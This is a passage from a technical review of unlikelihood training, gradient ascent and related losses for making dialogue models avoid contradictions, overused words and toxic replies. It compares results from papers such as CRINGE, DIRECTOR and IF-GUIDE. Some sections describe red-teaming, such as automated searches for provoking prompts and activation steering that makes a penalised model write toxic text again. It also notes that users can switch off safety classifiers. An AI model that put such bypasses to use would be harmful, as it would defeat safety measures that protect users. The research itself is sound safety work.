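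He and Glass had wondered whether their method taught a model to be polite or only to avoid certain words. Avoiding words would not work for contradictions, because the same sentence can be a good reply to one remark and a bad reply to another. But a toxic reply such as "I will kill you" is bad after almost any message, so a model can satisfy the loss by making those words unlikely in every context. Success with contradictions therefore does not guarantee that a model trained on toxic replies would learn to take the context into account.

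Li and colleagues measured only the probability of sentences they supplied, not whether the model contradicted itself less in its own replies. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a larger chatbot of 400 million weights and a different set of labelled contradictions. A classifier judged 79.3% of the original chatbot's replies free of contradiction, and 92.3% after unlikelihood training. F1 overlap in ordinary conversation stayed at 18.0 out of 100. The paper's own loss, which contrasts each unwanted token with a likely alternative, reached 96.5%, with an F1 of 18.4. As in the earlier tests, the original chatbot had not trained on the good examples either, and a classifier is a less reliable judge than a person. Still, the penalty on whole replies evidently carried over to the replies the chatbot wrote.

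### The cost of a larger α

The clearest evidence on how strong the penalty can be comes from another experiment by Li and colleagues, on vocabulary. Chatbots overuse common words. The words that make up 40% of human usage in the ConvAI2 conversations made up 49.1% of the model's. To correct this, the program penalised words in the model's own replies according to how much the model overused them. Each word had its own weight:

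β = (share in the model's text) × log(share in the model's text / share in human text)

A word that makes up 5% of the model's text and 4% of people's has a β of about 0.011. Its unlikelihood loss is multiplied by α × β, which is about 11 when α is 1,000 and about 0.011 when α is 1. Li and colleagues trained and released four versions of the model with different values of α.

| α | Perplexity | F1 | Common words as a share of the text |
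|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 11.4 | 0.199 | 49.1% |
| 1 | 11.4 | 0.200 | 48.3% |
| 10 | 11.9 | 0.201 | 45.9% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 0.190 | 43.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 0.174 | 39.9% |

At an α of 1,000, the model used common words almost exactly as often as people do, but its perplexity was 26% higher and its F1 13% lower than without the penalty. The share of the rarest words had barely risen, to 7.3% of the text compared with 10% in human conversation. Perplexity and F1 worsened gradually as α increased, and the model did not collapse even at a thousand times the lowest weight.

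People judged the models with middle values of α best. Li and colleagues showed them pairs of conversations between a person and a chatbot, and asked which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time. The models with an α of 10 and 100 beat the ordinary model by a significant margin. The models with an α of 1 and 1,000 did not, even though the one with an α of 1,000 came closest to the human use of common words.

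A value of α that is safe in one experiment is little guide to what is safe in another. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-part loss to teach mathematics, with an α of 0.0001. The good examples are 50,000 correct solutions by a stronger model, and the bad examples are 50,000 wrong solutions chosen because the model being trained gives them especially high probability. The loss penalises every token in the wrong solutions.

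Mu and colleagues argue that an α of 1 could make a model forget what it has learned, because part of the gradient contains the factor p / (1 − p), which is 99 when an unwanted token has a probability of 0.99. But this factor multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens, which then add up to 0.01, so the product stays below 1. The choice of examples may better explain the small α. The unlikelihood loss acts most strongly on probable tokens, and a long wrong solution to which the model assigns a high probability consists mostly of such tokens, many of them in valid steps.

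Small changes to α affected the results. On the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a model with 1.5 billion weights solved 35.4% at an α of 0.0001, 26.7% at 0.0003 and 30.2% at 0.0005. Training on the correct solutions alone, without the penalty, gave 35.0%. Across six sets of problems, the penalty lowered the average from 26.2% to 25.6%. Mu and colleagues mainly intended the penalty to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, since it leaves the model with a wider range of solutions to try. After reinforcement learning, the averages were 29.0% with the penalty and 28.4% without it. For a model with 7 billion weights, both averages were 41.3%.

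## What each loss does to the next-token probabilities

For a single unwanted token in a single context, gradient ascent and the unlikelihood loss move the logits in exactly the same direction. They differ only in the size of the move, which depends on how probable the token already is.

### The two gradients

Let p be the probability of the unwanted token and p_j the probability of any other token j. Under the softmax function, the derivative of log p is 1 − p with respect to the unwanted token's own logit and −p_j with respect to the logit of token j. Gradient ascent minimises log p, so it moves the logits the opposite way, by these amounts times the step size:

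unwanted token: −(1 − p)

every other token j: +p_j

The amounts add up to zero, because the other probabilities sum to 1 − p.

For the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), only the first link in the calculation changes. The derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, while that of −log(1 − p) is 1/(1 − p). The second is the first multiplied by p/(1 − p), the odds of the unwanted token, so the whole update is multiplied by the odds too:

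unwanted token: −p

every other token j: +p_j × p/(1 − p)

Welleck and colleagues derive the same factor in an appendix. The table shows how hard each method pushes the unwanted token's logit down.

| Probability p | Odds | Gradient ascent, 1 − p | Unlikelihood, p | Expected risk, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
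| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on improbable tokens, and the unlikelihood loss on probable ones. The last column gives the exact gradient of the expected risk for a one-token reply. It includes the factor p, which He and Glass dropped and Zhu and colleagues kept. For improbable tokens, this gradient is almost identical to that of the unlikelihood loss.

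The gradient-ascent loss has no lower limit, but its gradient with respect to any logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. However, this gradient does not shrink as the model unlearns an example. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simple linear classifier. Each step on an already unlearned example still moves the output by a constant amount, so the model can drift away in proportion to the number of steps.

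Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, call a loss token-saturating if its push on a token's logit shrinks to zero along with the token's probability. The unlikelihood loss fits this definition. They regard saturation as a weakness because the retain term determines where training ends once the push has faded. They tested 14 unlearning methods, and with every one, further training on 20 forgotten examples brought back much of the other forgotten text. At least four of those methods do not saturate, so saturation cannot be the only cause of this recovery.

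### Where the freed probability goes

Suppose a model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.6, "ugly" 0.3 and "kind" 0.1 after "You are", and training penalises only "stupid". With a step size of 1, the first step of gradient ascent changes the three logits by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. The first step of unlikelihood training changes them by 1.5 times as much.

| | stupid | ugly | kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
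| After one step of gradient ascent | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.120 |
| After five steps of gradient ascent | 0.002 | 0.975 | 0.023 |
| After five steps of unlikelihood | 0.107 | 0.786 | 0.107 |

In the first step of gradient ascent, "ugly" receives 87% of the probability that "stupid" loses. It would have received 75% if only the logit of "stupid" had changed, but the update also raises the other logits, and raises the logit of the more probable token most. After five steps, "kind" is less probable than it was at the start, although nothing penalised it.

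Unlikelihood moves the probability to the same tokens as gradient ascent, because the two updates point in the same direction. With small steps, the model follows the same path under both losses, and unlikelihood would eventually raise "ugly" to 0.975 too, but it slows down along the way. Lowering "stupid" from 1% to 0.1% takes one or two steps of this size with gradient ascent and more than 450 with unlikelihood. In practice, training would probably end before "ugly" reached 0.975.

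The pattern holds for larger vocabularies. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a model divides nearly all the probability among a few tokens, penalizing one of them sends most of the freed probability to the others. This may help explain why penalties alone worked for Zhu and colleagues, since a model that is reasonably good at mathematics probably has a correct step among its likely continuations. In a chatbot trained on Reddit, penalizing one insult may make another more likely.

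A model can also give the same answer in different words after unlearning lowers the probability of the original reply. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors that researchers train a model on and then try to make it forget. One answer stated that an author typically writes her books in English. After unlearning with a modified form of gradient ascent, the probability score for that answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model replied, "She mainly writes in English."

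To see whether this was typical, Li, Wang and colleagues sampled replies from the original model and grouped them by probability. According to ratings from a second language model, the most probable group was closest in meaning to the answers the researchers wanted to remove. Under plain gradient ascent, this group's probability rose at first and fell only as the model deteriorated. Under the modified form, its probability stayed high. A penalty on "I hate you" could likewise make "I can't stand you" more probable.

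### When the correct word is known

In Welleck and colleagues' original method, each position has a correct next token as well as unwanted ones. Ordinary training, applied at the same time, raises the correct token's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to its token's probability. If a single unwanted token has probability p and the unlikelihood term has weight α, the total downward push on its logit is p(1 + α), so at an α of 1 the unlikelihood term doubles the push from ordinary training. The logits of tokens that are neither correct nor unwanted rise only if p is above 1/(1 + α), which is 0.5 when α is 1.

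Above that threshold, the upward push on the correct word grows as the word becomes more probable, when it should shrink. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) criticises unlikelihood training for this, arguing that the model may fail to learn the correct word. The fault seems minor, though, because the push is always upward and, at an α of 1, is larger than the upward push on any other token.

Jiang and colleagues object more seriously that with several unwanted tokens, the loss may push one of them up. If "stupid" has probability 0.6, "ugly" has probability 0.3, and both are unwanted, the penalty on "stupid" raises the logit of "ugly" by 0.45, while the penalty on "ugly" lowers it by only 0.30. Ordinary training lowers it by another 0.30, so whether the logit rises or falls overall depends on α and on the other probabilities.

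Neither problem arises when the loss penalises a whole bad reply, because each position then has one unwanted token and no correct one. But the loss also doesn't specify which token should gain the probability that the unwanted one loses. The model has to learn that indirectly, from good replies in other contexts.

### Which words of an insult take the push

Both losses treat each token position in a bad reply separately. The probabilities below are invented, but a model would plausibly assign a low probability to "hate" as the second word and a high probability to "you" after "i hate".

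| Token | Probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| hate | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| you | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| end of sentence | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on "hate". Unlikelihood barely pushes on it, and 84% of its total push falls on "you" and the end token, so a loss can be bounded and still act mostly on the wrong tokens.

The push on "you" may be less misdirected than it looks, because it applies after "i hate", where a lower probability for "you" leaves more for "mondays". The push on the end token is harder to defend, because it does nothing to prevent "i hate you" and makes the model more likely to continue after generating it. He and Glass encountered the same problem with overused replies.

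Gradient ascent pushes hardest on the right word here only because "hate" is the least probable. If an angry message had already raised it to 0.9, gradient ascent would push it down by 0.1 and unlikelihood by 0.9. Neither loss contains any information about which word makes the sentence hostile. Frequent word avoiding, which He and Glass added to gradient ascent, does use some information from outside the model.

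Applying the unlikelihood loss to the whole sentence would not help much. The sentence has a probability of 0.0006, so the update would keep the relative sizes of gradient ascent's pushes but multiply each one by about 0.0006, leaving almost no training signal.

### The squeezing effect

When the unwanted token is already improbable, gradient ascent can change the probabilities of harmless tokens far more than it changes the unwanted token's. Suppose a model chooses the first word of a reply from four tokens, and training penalises "idiot".

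| | sorry | okay | maybe | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.099 | 0.0010 |
| After one step of gradient ascent | 0.799 | 0.139 | 0.062 | 0.0002 |

The probability of "sorry" rises by 0.099. Nearly all of that comes from "okay" and "maybe", because "idiot" had a probability of only 0.001 before the step. An unlikelihood step of the same size would leave the probabilities of "sorry", "okay" and "maybe" unchanged to three decimal places.

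Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier with a softmax output that a step of gradient ascent always lowers the penalised label and always raises the most probable of the others. What happens to the rest depends on the starting probabilities. For a small step, the gradients above imply that token j gains only if

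p_j > Σ_i p_i² − p(1 − p)

where the sum runs over all tokens except the unwanted one. In the example with "stupid", the right-hand side is −0.14, so both other tokens gain at first. In the example with "idiot", it is 0.54, and only "sorry" is above it. The effect is thus strongest when the model is confident and the unwanted token is already improbable. Both conditions are common in language models, which usually give most of their vocabulary almost no probability.

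Ren and Sutherland illustrated this with a classifier that had 50 labels and was fairly confident in seven of them. When they penalised the most probable label, its probability went to other probable labels and the rest hardly changed. When they penalised a label with a probability of about 0.00001, the most probable label rose sharply and all the others fell, including the others the classifier had been fairly confident in.

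Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights, which they trained by direct preference optimization on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The probability of both replies fell, and so did the probability of every other reply they tracked. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the model's top choice at each position. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ordinary training had raised the log-probability of the preferred replies by less, from −130 to −90. They suggest that the rising probability of the top choices could make a model repeat phrases.

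If penalties on improbable text cause the damage, making the rejected replies more probable beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by giving a model with 1.8 billion weights ordinary training on both the preferred and the rejected replies before preference training. After the ordinary training, it won 47% of comparisons against a model trained only on the preferred replies. After four passes of preference training, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. The other replies also lost probability more slowly, as the explanation predicts. This is fairly good evidence for the explanation, although it comes from one small model and automated judges.

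This result affects the choice of negative examples, because insults that a researcher writes by hand may be very improbable under the model, while replies that the model has just produced usually are not. Sequence-level unlikelihood training uses the model's own replies, so it avoids most of the problem. The probability threshold that He and Glass set for their hand-written sentences also avoids it to some extent. In unlearning, the forget set is often probable at first because the model has trained on it, but prolonged gradient ascent makes it improbable and then keeps lowering its probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) includes machine unlearning among the settings in which such negative gradients occur.

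### Shared weights, optimisers and longer training

All these calculations leave out how an update on one context affects other contexts, which share the same weights. Ren and Sutherland describe this effect by multiplying the push on the logits by a matrix that measures how much the same weights affect both the updated context and the other one. If the two contexts have little in common, updating one has little effect on the other.

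In their preference experiments, rewordings of the rejected replies became less probable even though the training data did not contain them. Their probability fell more slowly than that of the rejected replies but faster than that of rewordings of the preferred replies. Some of this spread is desirable for toxic replies, because a penalty on one insult also lowers the probability of other insults, but He and Glass found that the penalty can also lower the probability of common words in harmless text.

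The effect of each loss also depends on the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Adam, a very common optimiser, divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If the whole gradient became a thousand times smaller and stayed that way, Adam would eventually take steps about as large as before. The fading push of the unlikelihood loss therefore protects a model more reliably when ordinary training on good text supplies most of the gradient, because the penalty becomes a small part of the total as it fades. Many developers also clip gradients, scaling down any gradient above a set size. Clipping limits the damage from a single step of gradient ascent, but it doesn't make the push fade.

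An analysis of one training step may also not hold over thousands of steps. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the replies of fully trained models and checked, at earlier points in training, whether the penalty was moving the model towards those replies. In unlearning on TOFU with a penalty alone, the freed probability moved towards them throughout training, as the one-step account suggests.

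The pattern changed when the loss also rewarded good replies. In direct preference optimization, the penalty had no clear effect of this kind on prompts like those in the training data. On related but new prompts, it first moved the model away from its final replies and later towards them. Negative training and unlikelihood training on dialogue both combine a penalty with ordinary training on good replies, so the one-step account is probably less reliable for them than for gradient ascent alone.

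## Unlikelihood training on toxic dialogue

Penalizing one insult can make another more likely, and only experiments can show how much this matters in a real chatbot. Facebook's AI laboratory had both the unlikelihood loss and a large collection of toxic conversations by 2020, but the earliest direct test reported in its later papers is from 2022.

### The alternatives of 2020

Xu and colleagues paid crowd workers to provoke chatbots into offensive replies and to mark each reply as safe or unsafe. This produced 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those, so the dataset has roughly 10,000 offensive chatbot replies, each with the conversation that led to it. The loss in *Don't Say That!* requires this kind of data. Margaret Li, Y-Lan Boureau and Jason Weston, who co-wrote that paper, also worked with Xu. Xu's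 team used the data to train a safety classifier.

They also wanted chatbots that were safe without a separate classifier, because anyone who downloads a chatbot can switch the classifier off. They compared four methods for this, and unlikelihood training was not among them.

One approach was to filter the Reddit training data. Without filtering, the safety classifier flagged 15.9% of replies to Reddit messages by a chatbot with 400 million weights. Removing every flagged exchange from the training data reduced this to 5.8%. Removing everything written by frequently toxic users discarded more than twice as much data but left 11.1% of replies flagged. Xu and colleagues concluded that many people who are usually polite sometimes post something toxic.

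Blocking listed words during decoding did little to reduce flagged replies from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. The share of flagged replies fell from 10.0% to 9.1% with one word list and to 7.9% with another. The chatbot could still make offensive replies out of permitted words. A penalty that only taught a model to avoid certain words would have the same weakness.

The researchers add a control token to each training example to record whether the classifier judged the reply safe. When the chatbot writes, the program always supplies the "safe" token. This only lowered BlenderBot's share of flagged replies to 8.0%. Tokens for a calm style worked better in a smaller chatbot, lowering the share from 16.1% to 3.8%. But the advantage disappeared when people judged its replies in deliberately provocative conversations.

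The most effective of the four was to replace flagged replies with an offer to change the subject, which the researchers call "baked-in" safety. It cut BlenderBot's flagged replies to Reddit messages from 10.0% to 0.9%, but the chatbot changed the subject 66.1% of the time. When Xu and colleagues gave the replacement examples less weight, the chatbot changed the subject 29.3% of the time, and 3.3% of its replies were flagged. In polite conversations it almost never changed the subject, and its F1 overlap was slightly higher than before.

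Baked-in safety was less reliable against provocation. In 180 conversations from the crowd workers' collection, raters accepted 55.0% of the original chatbot's replies and 75.6% of the baked-in model's. They accepted 87.2% when the original chatbot ran alongside a similar classifier that changed the subject whenever it detected a problem, so there was still room for a better training method.

### Two output layers

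The test that eventually included unlikelihood took its design from a rival method. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a chatbot two output layers on top of one shared network. One is the usual layer, which computes a probability p for each possible next token. The other is a classifier, which estimates for each token the probability c that the text would still be acceptable if that token came next. The program combines them and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

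combined probability of a token ∝ p × c^γ

Suppose "stupid" has a p of 0.6 and a c of 0.5, while "kind" has a p of 0.1 and a c of 0.95. With γ at 5, the value Arora and colleagues used for toxicity, "kind" becomes about four times as probable as "stupid". A user with access to the program can turn the classifier off by setting γ to 0, much as they could turn off the separate classifiers of 2020.

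The main source of toxic text was Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a set of about 150,000 comments labelled for personal attacks. Most of the safety data consisted of single comments without replies, but a chatbot needs a message and a reply to train on. Arora and colleagues got the best results by using each comment as both the message and the reply, so a typical negative example was an insult answered with the same insult. These examples are artificial, but the original chatbot often did something similar by reusing offensive words from the message.

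The researchers then gave the chatbots toxic comments that had not been used in training. An independent classifier judged 60.7% of the original chatbot's replies safe, compared with 90.3% of DIRECTOR's, or 93.3% when the training of DIRECTOR's classifier layer was adjusted. People who read 150 replies from each chatbot judged 54 (36%) of the original's safe and 107 (71%) of DIRECTOR's. Both percentages are well below the classifier's, so the classifier was probably too lenient.

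Repetition was the only problem on which Arora and colleagues compared their method with unlikelihood training. Their method did better than token-level unlikelihood training and slightly worse than the sequence-level version.

### The direct test

Adolphs and colleagues used the same set-up five months later and included unlikelihood training on toxic text. Their review of earlier work mentions no such experiment from 2020 or 2021, and neither does the review by Arora and colleagues or the longer one in *Learn What NOT to Learn* (Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues, 2023). Theirs may therefore be the first published result for the unlikelihood loss on toxic dialogue.

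Adolphs and colleagues started from the same 400-million-parameter, Reddit-trained chatbot as in their contradiction test. They again combined ordinary training on good examples with unlikelihood training on bad ones. The table shows how often each of two tools judged the chatbot's replies to toxic Wikipedia comments to be safe. F1, out of 100, was measured on polite conversations.

| Training | Safe replies, main classifier | Safe replies, Perspective | F1 |
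|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

Unlikelihood training removed about two thirds of the unsafe replies according to the main classifier, and almost three quarters according to Perspective. The small rise in F1 suggests that it did not harm ordinary conversation. It also did better than methods that don't change the chatbot's weights. One such method, which used a classifier to choose among the original chatbot's candidate replies, produced a safe reply only 74.6% of the time, presumably because the candidates were often all toxic.

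As in the contradiction tests, the original chatbot had not been trained on the good examples, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the penalty.

CRINGE, the paper's own loss, did better still, with 99.9% on the main classifier, but the comparison is unfair because that classifier was also used to train it. In the second round of CRINGE training, the chatbot wrote new replies to the training messages, and the classifier labelled them as good or bad. CRINGE also scored 99.9% on Perspective, which played no part in the training, so most of the improvement seems real. However, the gap between unlikelihood and CRINGE is only about half as large on Perspective as on the main classifier.

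The one-round result of 94.5% is the better comparison because both losses trained on the same labelled examples. Unlikelihood training had no second round, although Welleck and colleagues got their best results against repetition by penalising the model's own output. Differences of a few points may also come mostly from settings, since DIRECTOR scored 90.3% in its own paper and 95.2% here.

The safe replies that Adolphs and colleagues print tend to be formulaic. After one toxic message, the CRINGE-trained chatbot said it was sorry and asked about hobbies, and after another it asked about pets. F1 cannot detect this pattern because it is computed on polite conversations. The chatbot appears to have learned on its own evasions similar to those that Xu and colleagues wrote into their training data.

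### Choosing a replacement token

CRINGE addresses Jiang and colleagues' objection that penalizing some tokens can raise the probability of others that are no better. Their own remedy is to compare the penalized tokens with the correct word. This works for repetition but not for a toxic reply, because a toxic reply contains no correct words.

Adolphs and colleagues therefore let the model supply a substitute. For each token of a bad reply, the program does the following:

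1. It finds the five tokens, other than the bad one, to which the model gives the highest logits.
2. It picks one of the five at random, in proportion to their probabilities.
3. It trains the model to prefer this token to the bad one.

If s_bad and s_new are the logits of the two tokens, the loss is

log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_new))

Differentiating it shows how it differs from unlikelihood. With p_bad and p_new for the two probabilities, the size of the push is

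q = p_bad / (p_bad + p_new)

Each step on the CRINGE loss lowers the bad token's logit by q times the step size, raises the substitute's by the same amount, and leaves every other logit alone. Unlikelihood lowers the bad token's logit by p_bad times the step size. q is never smaller than p_bad, because the probabilities of the bad token and the substitute cannot add up to more than 1. If the bad token has a probability of 0.01 and the substitute has a probability of 0.2, p_bad is 0.01 and q is about 0.05. This larger update on improbable tokens may explain some of CRINGE's advantage. CRINGE is still a saturating loss, because its update fades as the bad token becomes much less probable than the alternatives.

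However, the substitute can be another insult. In the earlier example, where "stupid" had a probability of 0.6, "ugly" 0.3 and "kind" 0.1, the program would pick "ugly" three times out of four. On average, the first step would raise the logit of "ugly" by 0.50 and that of "kind" by 0.21, compared with 0.45 and 0.15 for unlikelihood. CRINGE prevents probability from going to implausible tokens, but it has no information about which plausible tokens are polite. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a model that already offers reasonable alternatives. The second round helps, because if the chatbot switches to a different insult, the classifier can label that one as bad too.

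CRINGE had less of an advantage over unlikelihood training when the negative examples were more varied. People marked each chatbot reply in about 22,000 conversations as good or bad, for any reason. Training a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot on these judgements raised its F1 from 14.9 to 17.5 with unlikelihood and to 17.8 with CRINGE. Its perplexity was lower with unlikelihood (9.1) than with two rounds of CRINGE (10.8).

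Khalatbari and colleagues took a different approach to the missing alternative. They trained one auxiliary model on safe conversations and another on toxic ones, then trained the chatbot to bring its probabilities closer to those of the safe model and further from those of the toxic one:

loss = ξ × ordinary loss − γ × D(chatbot, toxic model) + λ × D(chatbot, safe model)

Here ξ, γ and λ are weights, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The safe model provides a target for every token in the vocabulary instead of a single substitute. D has a fixed maximum, so the reward for moving away from the toxic model is limited, whereas the gradient-ascent loss has no limit. Khalatbari and colleagues report that their model was up to four times less toxic than the chatbots they compared it with.

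### Unlikelihood during pretraining

All these methods correct a chatbot that has already learned from Reddit. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether it would be better to penalise toxic text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They trained models with 124 million weights from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of varied text, and used the Detoxify classifier to score each sentence for toxicity. They applied the ordinary training loss to sentences that scored below a threshold and the unlikelihood loss, with an α of 1, to the rest.

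The main alternative was conditional training, which uses control tokens from the start. A "good" or "bad" marker precedes each training sentence, depending on the sentence's score, and the model in use generates text after the "good" marker. The model still learns to predict toxic sentences, but only after the "bad" marker.

Korbak and colleagues tested the models' general ability by training them further on eight language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. To test how well the models resisted provocation, they had another language model write prompts over ten rounds, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples. The last column of the table gives the average toxicity of a model's replies to the most effective prompt.

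| Pretraining | Average score on language tasks | Toxicity after the most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 0.96 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 0.16 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 0.008 |

The model trained with unlikelihood was by far the most resistant to provocation. One of the three strongest prompts against it was the single letter "B", which suggests that the search found no effective prompt. Its toxicity also stayed low on a fixed set of difficult prompts.

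Unlikelihood training reduced the model's general ability. The model lost more than a sixth of what pretraining normally adds on the language tasks, measured against a network with no pretraining, which scored 53.4. It also did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage. Conditional training avoided nearly all of this damage, and Korbak and colleagues recommend it as the best compromise.

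The threshold may explain much of the damage. The researchers list it as 0.00078 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the loss must have penalised many harmless sentences. They also used Detoxify both to select the sentences to penalise and to score the results, so the low toxicity scores have the same weakness as CRINGE's 99.9%. But the model's vocabulary was about as varied as the ordinary model's, so it did not avoid toxicity simply by repeating the same few words.

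The success of unlikelihood training against toxicity did not carry over to personal information, such as email addresses. When Korbak and colleagues used the same loss against personal information, the model scored 72.9 on the language tasks, slightly above the ordinary model. However, it was the only specially trained model that resisted provocation no better than the ordinary one.

They also tried switching to these methods after 50% or 90% of ordinary pretraining. None of the resulting models was as safe as one that used conditional training from the start. Models seem to retain more of the toxic text they learn when the correction comes later.

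### Learning from toxic text without imitating it

Penalising toxic text makes sense only if the model needs to see it. One reason to include it is that a model may have to recognise abuse, for example as a content moderator. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) present SLUNG, a method meant to keep this ability without teaching the model to write abuse.

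SLUNG keeps toxic tokens in the context but does not train the model to predict them in the ordinary way. The model still learns to predict the harmless tokens that follow, and it has to use the toxic ones to do that well. The researchers compared two ways of treating the toxic tokens. The masked version gives them no loss, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalised for predicting them. The unlikelihood version penalises the model for predicting them.

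Wang and colleagues started from OLMo 1B, a model with about a billion weights that had been trained on heavily filtered text. They continued its training for four billion tokens, 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier scored the sentences in these documents for toxicity, and they applied the unlikelihood loss only to those scoring above 0.99. Applying it to borderline sentences as well made the model slightly worse.

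The researchers measured understanding by training a simple classifier to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using only the model's internal activity. They measured imitation by scoring the model's continuations of 2,000 prompts with Perspective. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same documents, and they wrote much less toxic text. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition.

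The model predicted harmless Reddit text less well with the unlikelihood penalty (perplexity 17.91) than with masking (17.14), while perplexity on the filtered text was practically the same for both. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the model away from the style of Reddit in general. Masking also made better use of larger amounts of toxic data.

They repeated the comparison with TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about fictitious authors, this time to teach a model facts about the authors without teaching it their names.

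| Training | Answers that contain an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. Models trained with either version of SLUNG usually wrote "he" or "she" instead. The penalty reduced the use of names only slightly more than masking did.

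These results suggest that a penalty may be unnecessary when a developer controls training from the beginning. OLMo had seen little toxic text, so it was enough not to train it to produce any. A chatbot that has already learned from Reddit to return insults may still need a penalty, because masking does not train it to stop.

### Penalising the tokens behind the toxicity

The text that a classifier flags as toxic may not be the text that makes a model toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to look for the text that does. These functions estimate, without retraining, how much the probability of a given output would change if one example were given slightly more weight in training.

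The method has three steps:

1. The program computes an average gradient for a set of toxic continuations and another for a set of harmless ones, and subtracts the second from the first. This reduces the influence of common words, which matter for both.
2. It uses the difference to score every token in the training data. It selects the tokens in the top 1%, together with their immediate neighbours, up to a limit of 2% of the data.
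3. It trains a model on all the data, with ordinary training on most tokens and a penalty on the selected ones.

The penalty is gradient ascent rather than unlikelihood. Training lowers log p for the selected tokens and trains on the others as usual, with equal weight on both. He and Glass used this combination of gradient ascent and ordinary training in 2019, and other researchers have used gradient ascent on toxic comments to unlearn toxicity.

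Removing influential text did not work nearly as well as penalising it. When Coalson and colleagues deleted the most influential half of the training examples, toxicity fell by only a third and perplexity rose by 21%. The table shows how the penalty affected models trained from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. A prompt counts as toxic if at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic.

| Model | Toxic prompts, before | After | Perplexity, before | After |
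|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 56.0% | 5.4% | 25.84 | 26.77 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 57.5% | 8.5% | 20.80 | 21.88 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 59.1% | 6.5% | 18.74 | 22.22 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 59.3% | 8.5% | 17.83 | 23.01 |

The larger Pythia model gave toxic responses to 35.7% of prompts after a classifier removed toxic examples from its training data, and to 43.3% after direct preference optimization. After unlikelihood training, perplexity rose by 19% in that model and by 29% in Llama. Coalson and colleagues attribute the increase to the small amount of training data. The penalty may also have contributed, since gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of tokens that are already improbable.

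The damage was much smaller when they applied the method to models that had already finished ordinary training. Toxicity fell by a similar amount, and perplexity rose by at most 6.5%. These models had up to 12 billion weights.

The same classifier, Detoxify, was used to select the toxic continuations and to evaluate the results. With a different classifier, designed to detect veiled hostility, the share of prompts that could lead the larger Pythia model to produce toxic text fell from 56.3% to 23.0%. This is still a large improvement, but it leaves almost a quarter of prompts that could produce something hostile.

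Coalson and colleagues say that their models never learn toxic representations. As evidence, they show that toxic words stay improbable at every layer of the network, whereas in the original model they become likely about halfway through. But another of their experiments is evidence against this claim. They computed the average difference in the network's final-layer activity between toxic and harmless prompts, then subtracted multiples of it while the model was writing. When they subtracted enough, the penalised model wrote toxic text for every prompt, so it had evidently kept the ability to write insults and learned to suppress it.

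## Gradient ascent as a method of unlearning

He and Glass did not call their method unlearning, a term used in research on deleting data from trained models. European and Californian privacy laws let people demand that a company erase their personal data, but deleting a record from a database does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Retraining the model without the record would remove that effect, but it is very expensive. According to *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025), researchers developed cheaper methods mostly for image classifiers before they turned to language models.

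### Image classifiers

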